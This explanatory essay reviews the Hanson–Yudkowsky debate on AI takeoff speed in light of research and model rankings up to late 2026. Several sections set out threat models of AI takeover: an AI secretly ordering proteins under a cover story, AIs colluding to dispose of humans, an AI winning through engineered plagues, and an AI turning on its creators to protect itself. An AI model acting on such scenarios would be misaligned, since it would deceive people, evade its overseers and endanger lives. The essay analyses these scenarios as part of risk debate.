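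In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. It reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side because centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of content that should have prevented sudden gains, turned out to be unnecessary. The program was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, and DeepMind hadn't needed a market of suppliers to build it. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself.

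Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression, that beats humans at particular tasks. He had never denied that people would find more such tools. He claimed that work across an economy requires complicated combinations of tools, and said the best test of this would be how complex broadly capable AI systems turn out to be.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalized much earlier and faster than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his position. This supports him on speed, but the gains came largely from bigger networks, more data and more chips, whereas in 2008 he had expected them to come from understanding.

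### Where recent progress came from

Researchers have since tried to measure how much each ingredient contributes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with an earlier estimate that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small model one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

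They then compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain. These figures come from models with at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and the experiments didn't vary the data.

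Yudkowsky can point to the transformer as an architectural insight that mattered more than all the small improvements together. But Hanson asked for evidence of a dense sequence of such insights, and this was a single one. The total gain was fewer than twelve doublings in eleven years, with researchers all over the world contributing. Gains simply multiply in Hanson's example, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, they got a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate results. Google published the transformer, so even a very powerful insight gave its discoverers no lasting monopoly.

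An insight that helps only at large scale is also of little use to a small project. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows. An AI that had twenty brilliant ideas overnight would then need more hardware to benefit from most of them. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully for a small project, that researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because they were scaling up at the time.

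Other work attributes most of the progress to data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the 2019 recipe already used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest architectural change. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better model designs has been to make large-scale training possible.

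In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experience in the field. He thinks the most important recent change in method was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on good datasets.

These results favor Hanson, but much of the gain came from choosing text better, since most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrapes of the web. One way to choose is to train a program to predict which text will improve a model, and that looks a lot like Yudkowsky's master trick for gaining content faster. AI researchers could also run such experiments automatically, which might speed up progress on data.

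A shortage of content could still slow a takeoff. One worry is that AIs will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

### Sharing between neural networks

Developers can now transfer abilities between models by distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post that scores the two men's predictions, noted that by 2023 hobbyists were using distillation to move knowledge and behavior from GPT-4 into smaller models. The models only need to share the ability to read and write text, so human language already serves as the shared standard.

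The post sides with Hanson on this point. It adds that developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, and that averaging the numerical weights of two related image generators can combine their abilities. Commenters objected that averaging works only when two networks start with the same weights and share their early training, which most large language models don't. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that separately trained networks store knowledge in incompatible ways, but this has mattered less than he expected because one model can learn from text that another writes.

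*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company can still keep its data and best algorithms secret, and that some innovations may work only with that company's own models and hardware.

### Why language models fit neither picture

In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled being asked whether his AI would use neural networks and answering "emphatically not". He thought people had to understand intelligence before they could safely build it. Companies built language models without that understanding.

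Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark held up no better, since language models learn from raw text with one fairly simple architecture. But he also told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do this by training on what people have written. The result is mixed by the test he proposed in 2017. The architecture is simple, while the trained network contains billions of learned numbers that nobody fully understands. The complexity he expected is there, but training produced it inside a single system, without needing a market of specialists to supply the parts. Content can therefore matter as much as Hanson believed and still accumulate in one company's model, at a rate limited by what the company can spend on data and chips.

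## Whether one project could pull ahead of the world

### UberTool and Engelbart

A company that gathers this much content in its own model still has rivals who can do the same. Hanson used UberTool, an imaginary company with tools that improve one another, to show how hard it is to outpace them all. In the first chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook, the reader plays a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in UberTool. The company plans to sell a few minor patents and keep the main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The potential return is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, and Hanson asks what would convince the reader that UberTool had such a chance.

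The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Engelbart had the key insights years before almost anyone else, yet they didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argues that this is because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

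Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Copying and pasting makes typing easier, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and Engelbart couldn't rewire the parts of the brain that do this. In Sotala's example, a 50% improvement to something that makes up 5% of a team's performance adds only 2.5% overall, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If it makes up half of the performance, the gain is 25%. In Yudkowsky's own example, Engelbart hopes for a 20% gain but gets only 2%, because he overestimated tenfold how much of the work was typing.

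Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders, which limited how much it could gain by improving its own tools. A software company, for example, buys its chips from one firm and its electricity from another, and can't improve either. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost to its own work raises the total by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a company in this position might as well sell its tools to everyone.

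### Amdahl's law and Häggström's objection

Sotala compares this argument to Amdahl's law. If one part of a job takes up a fraction f of the time and is made n times faster, that part then takes f/n and the rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/[(1 − f) + f/n]. With n = 1.5, the gain is 1.7% if f is 0.05 and 20% if f is 0.5. Sotala's example gives slightly higher figures, 2.5% and 25%, because simple multiplication treats f as a share of output rather than time. The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large n is.

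| Share of the work that gets faster (f) | Speedup if n = 1.5 | Speedup if n = 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 9.2 | 100 |

In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had answered Hanson. He supposed that writing takes up 2% of research and that an AI's own thinking would take up 90%. A better word processor soon stops helping because it leaves the other 98% of the work untouched. Häggström asked whether a self-improving AI wouldn't stall on its remaining 10% in the same way.

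The gains from the AI would also level off, but at a much higher point than those from the word processor, which can never speed up research by more than about 2%. The AI can speed it up almost tenfold. Once the AI thinks a hundred times as fast as before, its owner does research nine times as fast. Thinking then takes up only 8% of the time that research still requires, so further improvements to the AI's mind add little speed. A rival without such an AI would fall behind by about eight years' worth of work every year.

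Häggström also considered whether a better AI might find ways to speed up the other 10%, and asked why a word processor couldn't do the same. The answer seems to be that the AI is more general. A word processor can't redesign a laboratory, but an AI that can do 90% of research may well be able to work on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how AI progress could stall with an equation of the same form as Amdahl's law, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is the overall efficiency of an AI's algorithms and the AI itself improves only A₂. The AI can avoid the stall by improving A₁ too. Häggström's ceiling therefore lasts only as long as there is some necessary part of research that the AI can't improve.

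### What earlier first movers gained

Hanson agreed that whoever starts a new way of growing gains from it, but he thought the gains had shrunk with each transition. When humans first appeared, at most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone alive today. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied only about 20–50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm in time to survive. Industry gave its pioneers less still. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500 and has about 4% today. Hanson doubted that more than half of the people now alive descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that their share had grown by a factor of less than 2.5. (Half is actually 2.8 times 18%, but this hardly affects his argument.)

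Descendants are a poor measure of power, because Western European empires ruled much of the world without making up most of its population. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in wealth than in numbers, and that the leading nation in the next transition might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. British rule was harsh for many of the people under it, so that prospect is not reassuring. The pattern also rests on very few cases. Häggström made the same criticism of Hanson's related forecast of the next jump in growth, and said the forecast lacked a mechanism to explain why the regularity should continue.

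For the shrinking gains, at least, Hanson offered three explanations in his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*:

1. Economies now double in fewer generations than they used to. If a first mover's lead lasts for a fixed number of doublings, its descendants have fewer generations in which to outnumber everyone else.
2. People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its inventors having to displace anyone.
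3. Groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders.

Hanson considered the second and third trends fairly robust but warned that the first is sensitive to changes in the length of a generation. AI could reverse it, since a program can be copied in minutes. A reader of the post thought AI might also weaken the second, because a company that keeps its code on its own server is harder to imitate than a farm or a factory, whose workings anyone could see.

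Hanson lists fifteen factors that affect how far an industry's best competitor gets ahead. Its lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when the first to arrive can easily seize a valuable resource. Its lead shrinks when competitors buy from one another, leak information, share standards or face antitrust rules. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add two factors. One was how much the competitors' designs differ, and the other was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought these two factors, together with the advantage of earlier wins, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and neither addition appears in the final list. Sotala reports only that Yudkowsky doesn't disagree with that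 list.

In Hanson's scenario for emulations, the leading project is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. It starts selling emulated workers as soon as they cost less than human ones, because the revenue is too large to pass up even if selling them reveals its secrets. Customers and regulators then take months or years to adjust. The owners become far richer than Bill Gates, but they don't rule the world. AI companies have behaved much like this so far, selling access to models whose outputs their rivals can learn from.

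### Atomic bombs, nanotechnology and fast emulations

Yudkowsky's first counterexample was the short period in which only the United States had nuclear weapons. He contrasted it with computing, which he thought had never given one country such an advantage. Readers disputed both examples. One cited Colossus, the British computers that helped break German codes in the Second World War. Another asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only country with the bomb. The United States had its monopoly for four years and didn't use it to take over the world. So to take over, a country with a decisive weapon must also be willing to use it and able to govern afterward.

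His second example was molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. A factory that could make its own parts, its own solar cells and copies of itself would free its owner from outside suppliers, closing the second leak in Engelbart's loop. But in *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky didn't think this would necessarily let one country win. Machines that make 90% or 99% of their own parts would come before machines that make them all, so in a race between twenty-five countries, none would suddenly be the only one with self-replication. The winner would also need weapon designs, which take a lot of engineering.

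The danger is greater if emulations arrive after nanotechnology has already made computers extremely fast. Suppose one country is a day ahead of everyone else in getting emulations that can do research. In Sotala's version, they run a thousand times as fast as people and do a year's research in an hour, but at that speed an hour gives only about 42 days of research. The original post avoids this error because its emulations run ten thousand times as fast, which gives about fourteen months of research in an hour. Even at a thousandfold speed, the country would still gain 2.7 years of work from its one-day lead.

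Both versions assume that all of research speeds up together. One reader of the original post asked how much research time goes into thinking and how much into running programs and experiments, and whether faster minds would get results sooner from the Large Hadron Collider. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work still happens at normal speed, thinking ten thousand times as fast makes research only 99 times as fast. The one-day lead is then worth about three months of work instead of 27 years. Yudkowsky partly avoids the problem by assuming that nanotechnology speeds up manufacturing as well.

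He didn't expect this scenario to happen, but he meant it to show that a race becomes less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chains. Today, a laboratory result that promises batteries 50% better may never reach a factory, but it could start a military crisis if every country could rebuild its weapons within minutes. He also described a case with no such danger, in which the first emulations run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owner no special advantage.

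Hanson denied that production tends to become more local. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so ten times the output costs only about 4.6 times as much. Large specialized plants could therefore survive even in an economy based on nanotechnology, and an AI that depended on them would find it harder to arm itself unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that a clever enough AI could order a few proteins by mail under a cover story and build its first molecular machines from them. Hanson said this showed how extreme an intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming. His objection is fair, because an AI that can do this is already far ahead of everyone else, and the example doesn't show how it got there.

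### AIs as a group

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, humans could still lose. Under the same post, Yudkowsky described several AIs that keep pace with one another, trade improvements and take off together without caring about people. None of the improvements would work in a human brain, so humans would be slow and defenseless and contribute nothing, and the AIs might all benefit from getting rid of them.

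Hanson replied that coordination is hard. Humans have built many institutions to make it easier, and AIs would need these institutions to keep the peace among themselves. He argued that AIs would therefore avoid putting them at risk, and that it would be very hard to organize the extermination of humanity while leaving the institutions intact.

Yudkowsky thought that cooperation depends heavily on people's sense of honor. He said truly selfish people would have to spend far more on policing one another, and compared the result to failed states where the police stop buses to rob the passengers. Hanson agreed that evolved instincts help people cooperate with those they meet every day. But he said we have no such instincts for large-scale cooperation, which already depends on institutions, and that most economists would agree with him.

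Even if Hanson is right, his argument shows only that AIs would need institutions of some kind. Slave-owning societies had courts and enforced contracts while denying most legal rights to the people they enslaved. AIs could also change the rules gradually without breaking them. Hanson's argument is strongest in the early years, when humans would still own most of the property and run most of the institutions, so attacking them would disrupt everything else.

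### Sotala on winning without a hard takeoff

Three years after his summary appeared, Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that the question of takeoff speed was too narrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A hard takeoff would give an AI such a lead, but Sotala thought an AI could also gain one without a hard takeoff, just by being better at some form of attack than humanity is at defending against it.

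His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and fairly good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to take over abandoned human facilities. Attack may be easier than defense because defenders have to stop every attack. A small edge in one crucial skill might therefore be enough, regardless of how far intelligence can rise above the human level. The AI would also have to manage without human power plants afterward, which rules out many such plans for now.

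In a companion essay, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala listed four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. In one of them, people gradually hand over more of the economy to AIs that run it better, so the AIs gain the advantage without an attack.

Sotala later set a still lower threshold for a dangerous advantage. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he defined a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, such as hundreds of millions of deaths. An AI might turn on its creators without trying to take over the world, perhaps to protect itself from more powerful AIs, so a close race, which Hanson found reassuring, could give it a reason to act early.

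### The gaps in late 2026

No developer's public models are far ahead of the others. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, as Simon Willison reported on his blog. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

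The gap is also wider in some fields than in others. Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If Sotala is right that an edge in one crucial skill may be enough, the gaps in particular fields matter more than the overall gap.

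A leader can also use its lead to make money and spend that money on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies. Cheap rivals limit how far this process can go. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast the projects grow. If leader and follower both grow exponentially and the follower is L months behind, the leader's output is 2^(L/d) times the follower's, where d is the number of months each doubling takes. With a four-month lead, the leader produces twice as much as the follower if output doubles every four months, sixteen times as much if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times as much if it doubles every week.

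The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument from history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). If a lead of about thirty years was once enough for a nation to dominate others, and AI makes technology advance ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of its key steps.

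Hanson's first explanation for shrinking gains assumed that followers catch up faster as growth accelerates, so that a lead always lasts about the same number of doublings. Recent evidence fits this fairly well. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine, and METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. If the pace doubles while the gap halves, the leader is no further ahead in capability than before. These figures are rough, come from different measures, and cover only a short period.

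The public rankings also cover only models that outsiders can use. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and rivals can't learn from outputs they never see. A company that kept its best model for its own research could pull ahead without any change in the rankings. One sign would be how much computing power it used to run AI systems as researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this from any company.
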